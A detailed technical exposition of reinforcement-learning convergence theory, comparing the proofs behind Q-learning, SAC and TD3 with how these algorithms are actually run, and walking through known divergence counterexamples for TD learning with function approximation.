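Convergence with probability 1 can be too slow to be useful. Consider one state with one action, a reward of 0, a starting estimate of 1 and γ = 0.99. The correct value is 0, and each update with step size α multiplies the estimate by 1 − 0.01α. Halving the error takes about 10³⁰ updates with a step size of 1/t at update t, about 110,000 with 1/t^0.75, and 69 with exact backups.

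*Finite-Time Analysis for Double Q-learning* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier results in which a step size of 1/t makes convergence time grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). Its own bounds use step sizes of 1/t^ω, with ω below 1, and apply to tabular double Q-learning, a relative of the paired critics in TD3 and SAC.

### The theorem in Lean

Proofs of this type are easy to get wrong. Shangtong Zhang's *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) cites a 2012 paper on off-policy actor-critic methods in which a major result was wrong, according to its erratum, and a textbook whose second edition repairs a major gap in the first. Zhang therefore formalised the convergence of Q-learning in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks every step of an argument.

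The theorem checked in Lean covers a finite MDP in which a fixed policy generates a single trajectory. The reward is a fixed function of state and action. Every state-action pair must be reachable from every other, and the chain of visited pairs must be aperiodic. The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν with ν between 2/3 and 1, where t counts updates to all pairs, not just the current one. Under these conditions, the table converges to Q* with probability 1. A companion theorem covers linear TD, which evaluates a fixed policy with a linear approximator. For independent samples, Lean has checked both results for any step sizes with an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares.

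An unbroken stream is harder to handle than independent samples, because the current pair affects which pairs come next. The proof groups updates into blocks that grow long enough for the chain's final state in each block to be nearly independent of where the block began. This technique requires ν > 2/3, a limit that Zhang calls an artefact. A pen-and-paper proof for ν = 1 exists, but Lean has not checked it.

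The sup norm isn't smooth, so the proof uses a p-norm, (Σ|x|^p)^(1/p), which is smooth and approaches the sup norm as p grows. The required p can be very large. The average update changes rarely visited pairs only slightly, so its contraction factor is 1 − D(1 − γ), where D is the smallest sampling frequency of any pair, according to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*. For 52 equally frequent pairs and γ = 0.9, the factor is about 0.998, and the proof requires p above about 2,050.

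The formalisation does not cover convergence rates, step sizes outside the stated range, or a policy that changes as the table changes. The last omission rules out ε-greedy Q-learning on a single stream of experience, where the agent usually takes the highest-rated action and otherwise a random one. Zhang expects that case to need major changes to the framework. Lean also does not check that a given program implements the algorithm in the theorem.

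### Freezing the target with a table

A tabular learner can also use a frozen target by computing its targets from a second table Q⁻ and copying Q into Q⁻ after every K updates. Since the target entries are never more than K updates old, Tsitsiklis's result still implies convergence when the step sizes satisfy the usual conditions.

Weissmann and colleagues study a version in which the step size restarts at 1 after every copy. Within a cycle the target doesn't move, so each entry is simply estimating a mean, (TQ⁻)(s,a), by stochastic gradient descent. They assume that every update samples each pair with probability at least ξ, and they use the step size 1/(1 + ξk/2) at step k of a cycle. The expected error of the backup after K steps then falls as 1/√K. Inserting this into the recursion for inexact backups gives, in expectation,

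Eₙ₊₁ ≤ (γ + √(c₁/Kₙ)) Eₙ + √(c₂/Kₙ),

where Eₙ is the largest error at the nth copy and c₁ and c₂ depend on γ, ξ, the number of pairs, the noise and the size of Q*. With a constant K the last term never vanishes, so the bound levels off. If the numbers 1/√Kₙ have a finite sum, the table converges to Q* with probability 1.

An error made in cycle j shrinks by a factor of γ in each later cycle, so its effect by cycle N is proportional to γ^(N−j)/√Kⱼ. One extra update in cycle j therefore reduces the final error in proportion to γ^(N−j)/Kⱼ^(3/2). The most efficient schedule makes this reduction equal across cycles, which means multiplying K by γ^(−2/3) at every copy. For γ = 0.7, K grows by 27% per copy. The proof uses (1 + γ)/2 in place of γ to leave room for the √(c₁/K) term, so its K grows by only 11% per copy.

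Weissmann and colleagues bound the number of samples needed for an expected sup-norm error of ε as follows, up to constants:

| Schedule | Samples |
|---|---|
| Best constant K | log(1/((1 − γ)ε)) / (ξ² (1 − γ)⁴ ε² log(2/(1 + γ))) |
| Geometrically growing K | 1 / (ξ² (1 − γ)⁵ ε²) |

For γ near 1, log(2/(1 + γ)) is about (1 − γ)/2, so the bounds differ only by the logarithm in the first numerator. Both schedules are optimal for the same upper bound on the error, so a constant interval could still do as well on a particular problem.

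The constants are also large. The sample bounds require at least c₁/(μ − γ)² updates per cycle, with μ = (1 + γ)/2. For 52 equally sampled pairs, that is about 1.7 million updates for γ = 0.7 and 22 million for γ = 0.9. The experiments used constant intervals of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

The tabular experiment used a 4 × 4 grid with 52 state-action pairs, uniform sampling and 50 random seeds. The agent had to reach a goal while avoiding "bomb" squares with a reward of −3. Some squares gave a reward of −2.1 or +2.0 at random, which was slightly worse on average than ordinary squares but noisy enough to look attractive. At γ = 0.9, constant intervals of K = 1,000 and K = 10,000 levelled off at large errors, and only K = 100,000 brought the error down to around 0.1, compared with an optimal value of 0.46 at the start. At γ = 0.95, K = 1,000 failed throughout. Growing intervals kept reducing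 the error where short constant ones had stalled, although at γ = 0.95 a schedule that began at 1,000 could still end with a substantial error.

The second experiment trained DQN on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. To stay close to the theory, Weissmann and colleagues replaced the Adam optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent and lowered the step size from 0.01 to 0.0001 within each interval. Runs with short intervals sometimes failed, those with medium intervals learned quickly and then stalled, and those with long intervals learned slowly but succeeded. Lengthening the intervals helped runs that began with short ones and did not harm runs that began with long ones. The pattern matches the tabular analysis, but the theorem does not apply here because a network update changes many values at once and nothing bounds the sup-norm error of each regression.

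### Conditions that a typical run breaks

Deep RL code commonly keeps the step size constant, which violates the condition that the squared step sizes have a finite sum. In the one-state example with rewards of +1 or −1, now with γ = 0.9, a step size of 0.1 turns the update into Q ← 0.99Q + 0.1r, and the estimate keeps fluctuating around the true value of 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.71. A step size of 0.01 reduces this to about 0.22, but the influence of the starting guess takes ten times as long to fade. For Q-learning in general, *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* proves that with a suitably small constant step size, the mean squared error falls geometrically towards a floor proportional to that step size. In a deterministic problem, the estimates converge even with a constant step size because there is no noise.

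Ordinary Q-learning with a large constant step size and no frozen target failed to converge on the 4 × 4 grid. Weissmann and colleagues attribute this to heavy overestimation early in training.

Exploration is the other weak point. In the toy problem with states A and B, suppose a purely greedy agent starts in A with a table of zeros and happens to choose "stay". That entry becomes positive while "go" remains at 0, so the agent never leaves A. The table converges to 10 for "stay" and 0 for "go", but the correct values are 17.2 and 18.

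An ε-greedy agent with a constant ε would visit every state-action pair here infinitely often. Practitioners often reduce ε over time, and whether the theorem still applies depends on how fast they do so. If ε falls as 1/t and a state takes two random moves in a row to reach, the probability of visiting it at step t is of order 1/t². These probabilities have a finite sum, so the agent eventually stops visiting that state.

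The theorem allows the agent to visit some state-action pairs rarely, as long as it visits them infinitely often, but convergence can then be very slow. If one pair makes up a millionth of the samples and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed contraction factor of the average update is 1 − 10⁻⁸, and halving the error can take about 69 million updates even without noise. In a continuous state space like that of Lunar Lander, an agent may never see the same state twice, so it cannot visit every pair infinitely often as the theorem requires.

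## The proofs in the SAC and TD3 papers and how they are read

The convergence theorem for Q-learning requires a table, but SAC and TD3 control simulated robots whose joint angles vary continuously, so no table can list them all. Both papers still include a convergence proof. The TD3 proof extends the Q-learning theorem to two tables. The SAC proof covers policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's exact values and using them to choose a better policy, without any sampling.

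### Soft policy iteration

SAC maximises reward plus entropy. The entropy of a policy in state s is H(π(·|s)) = −E[log π(a|s)]. With two actions it ranges from 0, when the policy always picks the same one, to log 2 ≈ 0.69, when it picks at random. The soft backup adds the entropy bonus to the ordinary one:

(T_α^π Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′)], with s′ drawn from P and a′ from π.

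*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) sets the temperature α to 1 and scales the rewards instead, which has the same effect. It proves two lemmas and a theorem, all for a finite set of actions.

The evaluation lemma states that repeating the soft backup for a fixed policy π converges, from any starting function, to the soft values of π. The entropy of the next state does not depend on Q, so the proof counts it as part of the reward:

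r_π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γα E[H(π(·|s′))].

(The paper's appendix omits the γ, which does not affect the argument.) The soft backup is then an ordinary T^π with a different reward, and it contracts by γ in the sup norm. With a finite set of |A| actions, the entropy is at most log |A|, so the new reward is bounded.

The improvement lemma concerns the choice of a new policy from a given policy class. In each state, the new policy is the member of the class closest to the distribution proportional to exp(Q(s,·)/α), where Q holds the old policy's soft values. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the score

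E[Q(s,a) − α log π′(a|s)], with a drawn from the candidate π′.

The old policy belongs to the policy class, so the new one scores at least as well in every state. Hence T_α^new Q_old ≥ Q_old at every state-action pair. A backup preserves order, meaning that larger inputs never give smaller outputs, so applying T_α^new again never lowers the values. By the evaluation lemma, the values converge to the new policy's soft values, which are therefore at least as high as the old policy's at every pair.

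The theorem shows that alternating exact evaluation and exact improvement leads to a policy whose soft values are at least as high as those of any other policy in the class at every state-action pair. The values rise with each round and are bounded, so they converge. At the limit, no policy in the class has a better score in any state, so by the argument of the improvement lemma, none has higher soft values.

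Haarnoja and colleagues give no rate, but their inequalities imply one. Let Q_best be the soft values of the best policy in the class. The new policy has the highest score in every state, so Q_new ≥ T_α^new Q_old ≥ T_α^best Q_old, and

0 ≤ Q_best − Q_new ≤ T_α^best Q_best − T_α^best Q_old ≤ γ‖Q_best − Q_old‖∞.

Each round therefore shrinks the largest gap by at least a factor of γ, the same rate as exact value iteration.

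"Best" here refers to reward plus entropy. Take a single state with two actions that both lead back to it, with rewards of 1 and 0, γ = 0.9 and α = 1. A policy that picks uniformly at random has a soft value of 11.9. The two actions' values differ by 1, so the improvement step gives the better action a probability of e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73. This raises the soft value to 13.1, and further rounds change nothing. The policy's ordinary return is 7.3, while always taking the better action would give 10. At α = 0.1, the same procedure gives a return of almost exactly 10.

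### A condition the theorem leaves unstated

The improvement step picks a distribution for each state separately. A neural network shares its weights across states, so changing the policy in one state can change it in another.

Suppose every policy in the class goes right with the same probability p in two states, and the episode ends after the move. In the first state, right is worth 1 and left 0. In the second, right is worth 0 and left 3. With α = 1, the best p is about 0.73 in the first state and 0.05 in the second, so no policy in the class solves the improvement step in both. Minimising the average divergence over the two states, as SAC does with its actor loss, gives p ≈ 0.27. Compared with p = 0.5, this raises the soft value of the second state from 2.19 to 2.78 but lowers that of the first from 1.19 to 0.85. State-action pairs that lead to the first state therefore lose soft value,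 so the lemma's conclusion fails. No policy in the class is best in both states, so the theorem needs a class in which the distribution in each state can be chosen freely.

The stated conditions are easier to relax. The finite action set is needed only to keep the entropy bounded. For continuous actions between −1 and 1, the entropy of a density is at most log 2 per dimension, but it has no lower limit. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01 has an entropy of about −3.2, and narrower ones have lower entropy. The evaluation lemma holds again if the standard deviation has a lower bound and the mean is bounded. The improvement lemma does not need an exact minimiser either, since any change that raises the score in every state is enough. Only the claim that the limit is the best policy in the class depends on solving the step exactly.

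### What SAC replaces

SAC approximates both steps with neural networks. In their experiments, Haarnoja and colleagues took one gradient step on the critics and one on the actor after each environment step, using 256 transitions from a replay buffer of the last million.

Evaluating a policy accurately takes hundreds of backups at the papers' discount of 0.99, yet SAC changes the policy after every critic step. Fitting the critic perfectly would not solve this, because zero loss means only that the critic matches one backup of the target network on the sampled pairs. Suppose a state returns to itself with a reward of 1 and there is no entropy bonus. If the target network outputs 0, a critic that outputs 1 has zero loss, although the true value is 100.

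SAC uses the smaller of its two critics' estimates in its targets and its actor loss, but the lemmas do not include this minimum. Taking the minimum would be harmless in exact evaluation, because it cannot increase the largest gap between two sets of estimates.

The improvement lemma compares values, but SAC's actor, like TD3's, follows the slope of the critic with respect to the action. A critic can have accurate values but misleading slopes. If its error is 0.01 × sin(1000a), its values are off by at most 0.01, but its slope is off by up to 10. A sup-norm bound on the critic's error therefore doesn't constrain the direction in which the actor moves.

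The theorem holds at every temperature, but training is sensitive to the choice of temperature. The first version of SAC used a reward scale of 5 on four tasks, 10 on one humanoid task and 20 on another. When the scale was too small the policy stayed nearly uniform, and when it was too large the policy became nearly deterministic and settled on poor behaviour.

In their follow-up paper, Haarnoja and colleagues restate the theorem for a constant temperature and then tune the temperature during training, raising it when the policy's entropy is below a target. They derive this rule from the problem of maximising return subject to a minimum entropy at each time step. The derivation works backwards from a final step and gives each step its own temperature, but the practical rule uses one temperature for all steps. Methods that take incomplete optimisation steps, as this one does, converge under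 convexity assumptions. Haarnoja and colleagues write that these assumptions do not apply to neural networks, but the approach still worked in practice.

### The TD3 theorem

Fujimoto and colleagues prove convergence for clipped double Q-learning with two tables, Q^A and Q^B. After a transition (s, a, r, s′) the learner computes

a* = the action with the largest Q^A(s′,·),

y = r + γ min(Q^A(s′,a*), Q^B(s′,a*)),

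and moves both Q^A(s,a) and Q^B(s,a) towards y with the same step size β. The conditions are largely those of the Q-learning theorem: a finite MDP, a discount below 1, a lookup table, infinitely many visits to every pair and suitably shrinking step sizes. In addition, both tables must receive infinitely many updates, and the rewards must have finite variance. Both tables then converge to Q* with probability 1.

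The proof first shows that the gap between the two tables goes to zero. Each update moves both entries towards the same target y, which multiplies their difference by 1 − β. Since the step sizes have an infinite sum, repeated updates shrink every gap to zero. With step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, for example, 99 visits to a pair reduce its gap to a hundredth of its initial size. The clipped target differs from the ordinary Q-learning target by at most γ times the largest gap, so Q^A follows Q-learning with an error that also goes to zero. A lemma from an earlier proof for SARSA shows that Q^A still converges despite this error, and Q^B has the same limit because the gap between them vanishes.

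The theorem thus covers a situation in which the minimum eventually has no effect, whereas TD3 uses the minimum to counter overestimation by critics that disagree. Two networks with different initial weights can agree on the pairs in the replay memory and still differ at actions missing from it, where the actor may search for high values. A gap that stayed at 0.1 would lower targets by up to 0.099 at γ = 0.99, and the bound for inexact backups would then allow a long-run error of up to 9.9.

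The theorem also replaces TD3's actor with an exact maximum over a finite set of actions, whereas TD3 takes its target action from a slowly updated copy of the actor network. Fujimoto and colleagues argue for delaying the actor's updates until the value error is as small as possible. They settle on two critic steps per actor step because the critics train only once per time step, so a longer delay would leave the actor with too little training. They compare the result to two-timescale algorithms, which are often used in convergence proofs with linear approximators. Those proofs typically let the actor's step size become vanishingly small relative to the critic's, whereas TD3 keeps the ratio of critic to actor updates fixed at two.

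The most consequential omission is target smoothing, in which TD3 adds random noise to the target action, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and clipped at ±0.5. In an example with one state that leads back to itself, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 give a reward of 1 and all others give 0. With γ = 0.99, always choosing action 0 has a value of 100. Noise keeps the target action inside the rewarded range only 38% of the time, so exact smoothed backups for this actor give action 0 a value of about 39. These backups still contract, but they converge to the values of a noisy policy, as Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge.

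If the actor instead always chose the action the critic values most, the smoothed backup would not be continuous. Suppose the critic has a broad peak and a narrow peak, both of height 1, with values close to 1 for some distance around the broad one and close to 0 around the narrow one. If the narrow peak rises slightly, the best action moves there, and the smoothed value falls from about 1 to about 0.4. An arbitrarily small change in Q can therefore produce a large change in the backup, so the backup is not a contraction.

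### Theorems and implementations side by side

| | SAC theorem | SAC as run | TD3 theorem | TD3 as run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Finite set | Continuous | Finite set | Continuous |
| Values | One exact function | Two neural critics | Two tables | Two neural critics |
| Policy | Best member of a class, solved exactly in every state | Squashed Gaussian network, one gradient step on an average over replayed states | Exact maximum of Q^A | Deterministic network, one gradient step on an average over replayed states |
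| Evaluation before each policy change | Run to its limit | One gradient step | One update of one pair | Two gradient steps |
| Data | None, since expectations are exact | Last million transitions | Every pair infinitely often | All transitions of the run |
| Targets | Current values | Slow-moving average of the weights | Current tables | Slow-moving copies of the critics and actor, with noise |
| Step sizes | None | 0.0003, with the Adam optimiser | Shrinking | 0.001, with Adam |
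| Entropy weight | Fixed | Fixed at first, tuned in the follow-up | None | None |
| Proven limit | Best policy in the class for reward plus entropy | None | Q* | None |

"Squashed" means that SAC draws from a Gaussian and passes the result through the function tanh, which keeps actions between −1 and 1.

### What the authors claimed

Haarnoja and colleagues mostly describe their result accurately. In the introduction, they say they will prove that policy iteration converges and then present a new algorithm based on an approximation to it. They write of soft policy iteration that "we can perform it in its exact form only in the tabular case". They are less precise in the related work section, where they contrast SAC with an earlier algorithm and write that "our method converges to the optimal policy from a given policy class", whatever the parameterisation. "Our method" reads most naturally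 as SAC, for which the paper has no such proof. The follow-up paper repeats the sentence.

Fujimoto and colleagues claim less about convergence in the TD3 paper. The abstract does not mention it, and the main text refers in one sentence to a proof "in the finite MDP setting", with the details in the supplement.

### Two applications of the TD3 proofs

Later papers sometimes omit these qualifications. Two engineering papers show how this can happen, but two cases are too few to establish how often it does.

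Wu, Scaglione and Arnold (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Dynamic Optimal Power Flow Control*, adapt TD3 to schedule generators and batteries in a power grid. They state in the abstract that they prove the critic and actor networks converge. They state the critic theorem under the conditions of the TD3 theorem, including a finite MDP and a lookup table, with the conclusion that "constrained TD3" converges to Q*, and refer to the TD3 supplement for the proof. But the algorithm they train has neural critics, and the voltages, battery charges and power outputs are continuous, so the theorem concerns a different algorithm.

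Their algorithm also imposes physical limits on the actor, so its targets do not use the maximum over all actions. This gap is easier to fix, because a backup that maximises over only the feasible actions is still a contraction, and its fixed point gives the best values achievable with those actions.

In analysing the actor, Wu and colleagues assume that the critic has reached Q*, that the inner optimisation always finds a local optimum, and that the constrained problem has a saddle point, where neither the actor's weights nor the penalties for violated constraints can improve. From these assumptions they conclude that the updates converge to a saddle point. They list their conditions, so a reader who checks them can see that the theorem is tabular, but the abstract does not indicate this.

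*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Practical Phase Shift Optimization* (Hashemi, Ali and colleagues, 2021) drops the conditions from a different TD3 result, Fujimoto and colleagues' finding that actor-critic methods overestimate values. The paper uses TD3 to steer radio signals off a reflecting surface in a factory. It restates the finding as a lemma in which the critic's average estimate for the actor's actions is always at least the true value.

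The original requires that the actor's step be small enough and that the critic not underestimate, on average, the policy that a step along the true value gradient would produce. Without these conditions the claim is false, since a critic that starts at 0 when the true values are 100 underestimates. Hashemi and colleagues use the lemma only to motivate the choice of TD3, so omitting the conditions does not affect their simulation results.

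Other authors read the SAC theorem more carefully. Zorba and Valko (2026), in *An Analysis of Mirror-Descent Soft Actor-Critic*, point out that its guarantees hold only for a finite action space and an exact policy improvement step, and that the optimal policy may lie outside the policy class. They then analyse an algorithm that takes one actor step at a time. An earlier analysis of SAC with discrete actions also brings the theory closer to the algorithm, but it is still limited to the tabular setting.

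### Discrete SAC with a table

Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025), in *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, study a version of SAC for finite action sets, such as the buttons of an Atari game. They separate the entropy weight in the actor, α, from the one in the critic, ζ. In each round, their tabular algorithm applies m exact soft backups to the current estimates instead of evaluating the policy fully. It then updates the policy as

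π_new(a|s) ∝ [π_old(a|s) · exp(ηQ(s,a))]^(1/(1 + αη)).

The step size η determines how much the new policy depends on the old one. As η goes to infinity, the new policy becomes proportional to exp(Q/α), which is SAC's improvement step.

After K rounds, with |A| actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest gap to the optimal soft value is at most of the order of

ln K / (K(1 − γ)³) + γ^m / (K(1 − γ)⁵) + |α − ζ| ln |A| / (1 − γ)³,

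leaving out constants and further logarithms. If the two entropy weights are equal, the last term disappears and the gap shrinks roughly as 1/K. So full evaluation between policy changes is unnecessary in a table, and a single exact backup is enough.

The bound applies to a mixture that picks one of the K policies at random and then follows it, so it does not guarantee that the last policy is good or that the policies converge. The proof uses a step size that shrinks on the order of 1/(αt) at round t, while discrete SAC corresponds to an infinite step size. The constants are also large enough that, at γ = 0.99 with m = 1, the second term falls to 1 only after about 10¹⁰ rounds.

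The bound is smallest when the entropy weights match, but Asad and colleagues found that on Atari, discrete SAC with an automatically tuned α performed poorly when ζ = α and much better when ζ = 0. Across 20 games, the version without critic entropy had an interquartile mean human-normalised score of 0.92, compared with 0.78 for DQN. This does not contradict the theorem, because the bound applies to reward plus entropy, while the Atari score counts only game points. However, the last term of the bound is nearly useless when ζ = 0. With four actions, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, it is about 14,000, although no soft value can exceed about 101.

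### SAC with one actor step at a time

Zorba and Valko keep the continuous actions, the tanh squashing and the single gradient step on the actor. They analyze the algorithm at the population level, where every gradient is an exact expectation. Before squashing, the policy is a Gaussian with a fixed covariance and a mean that is linear in given state features, with weights confined to a ball. The fixed covariance and bounded weights keep the entropy bounded, even though the log-density of a squashed Gaussian is unbounded near the edges of the action range.

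They assume that, at every iteration, the critic is within ε_crit of the current policy's true soft values in the sup norm. They argue that, in many implementations, training a sufficiently rich critic for long enough on a frozen policy achieves this. However, standard SAC does not freeze the policy, and separate theorems are needed to establish whether a neural critic can reach this accuracy. The critic must also be twice differentiable in the action, which rules out the ReLU critics of the original SAC.

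Another assumption is that the distribution of starting states covers the states that the optimal policy visits. This assumption fails for a robot that always starts standing still and must learn to walk, because walking takes it through states in which it never starts.

The actor follows a moving target policy. In standard SAC the target is proportional to exp(Q/α) and can change abruptly when the critic does. Zorba and Valko also study a damped target, known as policy mirror descent:

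target_new ∝ target_old^(1 − αλ) · exp(λQ).

A small λ makes the target move slowly, and λ = 1/α recovers the standard one. They prove that the actor's loss is strongly convex, with a single minimum that gradient descent approaches steadily, if the critic is not too curved relative to the temperature. With one action dimension the condition is

|d/da[(1 − a²) · dQ/da]| < 2α for every state, action and iteration.

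The condition is restrictive because integrating it shows that the values of any two actions in the same state differ by less than 4α ln 2, or about 2.8α. The target policy's density at its most likely action is then less than 16 times its density at the least likely one. A controller that must reliably avoid a fatal action would usually need a much larger ratio. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the actor's loss may still behave well when the condition fails.

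Under these assumptions, the gap between the optimal soft value and that of the best policy found in N iterations is at most of the order of

N^(−1/5) + ε_crit + (an error because squashed Gaussians cannot match every target).

The exponent comes from a trade-off in λ. A slow target delays improvement, which adds a term of order 1/(λN), while a fast one is harder to follow, which adds a term of order λ^(1/4). Choosing λ proportional to N^(−4/5) makes both terms shrink as N^(−1/5), so halving this part of the bound takes 32 times as many iterations. Because λ depends on N, the number of iterations must be fixed in advance.

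This is a best-iterate guarantee, so the policy may get worse after its best iterate, and finding that iterate would require evaluating every policy along the way. The rate also applies only to the damped target. For the standard SAC target, the corresponding bound on how closely the actor follows it contains a term proportional to 1/α inside a fourth root, and this term does not shrink with more iterations. The bound therefore leaves open whether standard SAC converges, even with exact gradients and an accurate critic. Zorba and Valko name sampling and critic training as the main omissions from their analysis.

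## Counterexamples to convergence with function approximation

Zorba and Valko assume an accurate critic, and the tabular theorems show that values become accurate when each one is stored separately. In several small problems where states share weights, training can drive the values to infinity, even though the exact backup is a contraction.

Most of these problems have one action per state and no rewards, so the correct value is 0 everywhere. With a single action, there is no policy to improve, and Q(s,a) reduces to a state value V(s). The learning rule is temporal-difference (TD) learning, the semi-gradient update of the DQN loop without the maximum.

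### Two states and one parameter

*Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) describes how TD learning can diverge when states are sampled with the wrong frequencies or when the approximator is nonlinear.

Two states are enough for the sampling problem. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. The approximator gives state 1 the value θ and state 2 the value 2θ, so its single parameter represents the correct values exactly at θ = 0. The exact backup replaces both values with 2γθ. No choice of the parameter gives both states that value unless θ = 0. As in the earlier fit of (0.6, 1.2) to the target (1, 1), the best parameter under equal weights is 0.6 times the common target. Each round therefore turns θ into 0.6 × 2γθ = (6γ/5)θ. With γ = 0.99 one round looks like this:

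| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | θ | 2θ | 2θ |
| After the exact backup | 1.98θ | 1.98θ | 1.98θ |
| After the fit | 1.188θ | 2.376θ | 2.376θ |

The backup shrinks the largest value by 1%, and the fit then increases it by 20%. Ten rounds multiply the values by 5.6. The values also grow without bound, at different speeds, for every γ above 5/6 and every nonzero starting θ.

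Asadi, Sabach and colleagues (2023), in *TD Convergence*, trace the growth to the updates at state 1. If the learner trains on that state alone, the fit is perfect and θ becomes 2γθ, because raising the value of state 1 raises its own target twice as much. Training on state 2 alone gives γθ, which shrinks. If state 1 makes up a fraction d of the data, each round multiplies θ by 2γ(2 − d)/(4 − 3d). This factor is below 1 when

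d < 4(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ),

which at γ = 0.99 means that state 1 must supply less than 3.9% of the data.

A learner that follows the chain meets this condition easily. It leaves state 1 once and never returns, so in the long run all its data come from state 2 and θ shrinks by a factor of γ per round. The condition can also hold with restarts. Suppose every episode starts in state 1 and each step in state 2 ends the episode with probability 0.01. State 1 then supplies about 1% of the data, below the 7.5% limit from Asadi and colleagues' formula.

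Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that if the sampling distribution differs from a chain's long-run distribution, TD diverges for some chain with that same long-run distribution and some linear approximator.

Freezing the target does not prevent divergence in the two-state example, since the calculation above already freezes it and solves every regression exactly. If the target is instead copied after only K gradient steps, θ is multiplied between copies by 6γ/5 + qᴷ(1 − 6γ/5), where q < 1 is the factor by which one step shrinks the distance to the regression's solution. This multiplier exceeds 1 for every K whenever 6γ/5 does. It also equals the bound that van der Werf and colleagues derive for the outer loop, so their condition on the sensitivity to the frozen target is exact in this case.

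TD3's two critics would not prevent divergence either. Both fit the same target, so they agree after one exact regression, and their estimates stay equal as they grow.

### Baird's star

In the two-state problem the approximator cannot represent the backup. Leemon Baird's 1995 example, from the paper *Residual Algorithms*, removes that limitation, and TD still diverges. The version in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* has seven states and eight weights:

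V(i) = 2wᵢ + w₈ for states 1 to 6, and V(7) = w₇ + 2w₈.

The weights can represent any set of seven values. The policy under evaluation always moves to state 7. A different policy gathers the data, moving to state 7 with probability 1/7 and otherwise to one of the other six states at random, so it visits all seven equally often.

To evaluate one policy with another's data, the learner multiplies each update by an importance ratio, the probability of the action under the evaluated policy divided by its probability under the data-gathering policy. The ratio is 7 for a move to state 7 and 0 for any other move. With these ratios, the average update at each state uses the evaluated policy's backup. They do not correct how often each state appears in the data, although the evaluated policy would spend all its time in state 7.

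Suppose the first six weights are equal, and write u for the value of the outer states and v for the value of state 7. With a step size of η, the average update is

u ← u + (η/7)[10(γv − u) − 2(1 − γ)v]

v ← v + (η/7)[12(γv − u) − 5(1 − γ)v].

The textbook starts with every weight at 1 except w₇ = 10, which gives the six outer states a value of u = 3 and state 7 a value of v = 12. At γ = 0.99, the target for every state is 11.88. State 7's value is already above the target, but the first update with η = 0.01 raises it by 0.15. This happens because the outer states' values are below the target, so their updates all increase the shared weight w₈, which counts double in state 7's value. The increase in v then raises the targets. In the long run, the values double about every 290 updates, and the weights diverge.

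A frozen target stabilises Baird's star, although it has no effect on whether the two-state example diverges. The approximator in Baird's star can represent every function, so the projection Π changes nothing, and solving each regression exactly would reproduce exact value iteration. The eigenvalues of the update show that partial solutions are enough. With η = 0.01 and average updates, the loop converges if it takes about 77 or more gradient steps between copies.

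### A spiral with on-policy data

Both examples so far need data that the evaluated policy would not produce. With a linear approximator and on-policy data, TD converges under standard conditions, by the theorems for linear methods. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's other example shows that TD with a nonlinear approximator can diverge even when the data are on-policy.

The chain has three states and the transition matrix

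P = [[½, 0, ½], [½, ½, 0], [0, ½, ½]],

so each state either repeats or passes to the next in the cycle 1 → 3 → 2 → 1. The chain visits all three equally often. The approximator has one parameter, and in convenient coordinates its values for the three states are

V = e^(εθ) · (cos x, cos(x − 120°), cos(x + 120°)), with x = (√3/2)θ radians.

The spiral is infinitely differentiable in θ. Bhatnagar and colleagues reused it in 2009 to test a corrected form of TD, setting ε to 0.05 and rounding √3/2 to 0.866.

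The three values always add up to zero, so together they define a point in a plane. As θ grows, the point moves along a spiral that gets 44% larger with each turn. As θ goes to minus infinity, the spiral approaches the origin, which is the correct answer.

At γ = 0.9, the exact backup shrinks any point of the plane to 45% of its distance from the origin and turns it by 60° in the direction the spiral winds outwards. Values stored in a table could follow the backup freely and would go to zero. Changing θ moves the values only along the spiral, which runs almost at right angles to the direction of the origin. For a point at distance 1, the backup pulls inwards by 0.775 and sideways by 0.390. Multiplying each pull by the spiral's movement in that direction gives an outward push of 0.866 × 0.390 = 0.338 and an inward push of 0.05 × 0.775 = 0.039. The outward push is larger at every point, so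 θ keeps rising. In the limit of small steps, the values reach infinity in finite time. Starting from θ = 0, this happens when the number of steps times the step size is about 67.

When the target is frozen, the optimiser alone can determine whether the values converge, even with the same backup, data and function class. If gradient descent follows the spiral to the nearest minimum of each regression, the values grow by about 6% with every refresh of the target. A global search would find a better fit on an inner turn of the spiral, at about half the current distance from the origin, and the values would converge to zero.

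Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019), in *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning*, tested how robust the divergence is. They added reverse moves around the cycle with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.23, and found that learning converged when reverse moves were likely enough. If the reverse moves replace forward ones, the calculation above gives a threshold of about 0.22. They also found convergence with targets that use three steps of real reward. Three backups rotate the values by 180°, so the update has no component perpendicular to them.

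### Whether ordinary networks can do this

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called their approximator "somewhat contrived" and left open whether standard neural networks can diverge in the same way. Brandfonbrener and Bruna answer part of the question for networks whose output is multiplied by c^k, for some fixed k, when all the weights are multiplied by c > 0. ReLU networks without biases have this property. Scaling all the weights of such a network moves its values directly towards or away from zero, whereas the values in the spiral example can barely move in that direction.

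They prove that under on-policy data, with expected updates and in the limit of small steps, the values keep returning to a region of radius ‖R‖/(1 − γ) around zero. Here ‖R‖ is the size of the rewards in the norm weighted by how often the chain visits each state. With no rewards, as in the spiral problem, the values therefore come arbitrarily close to the correct ones. With rewards of 1 and γ = 0.99, the radius is 100, as large as the largest possible true value, and the values may keep moving inside the region.

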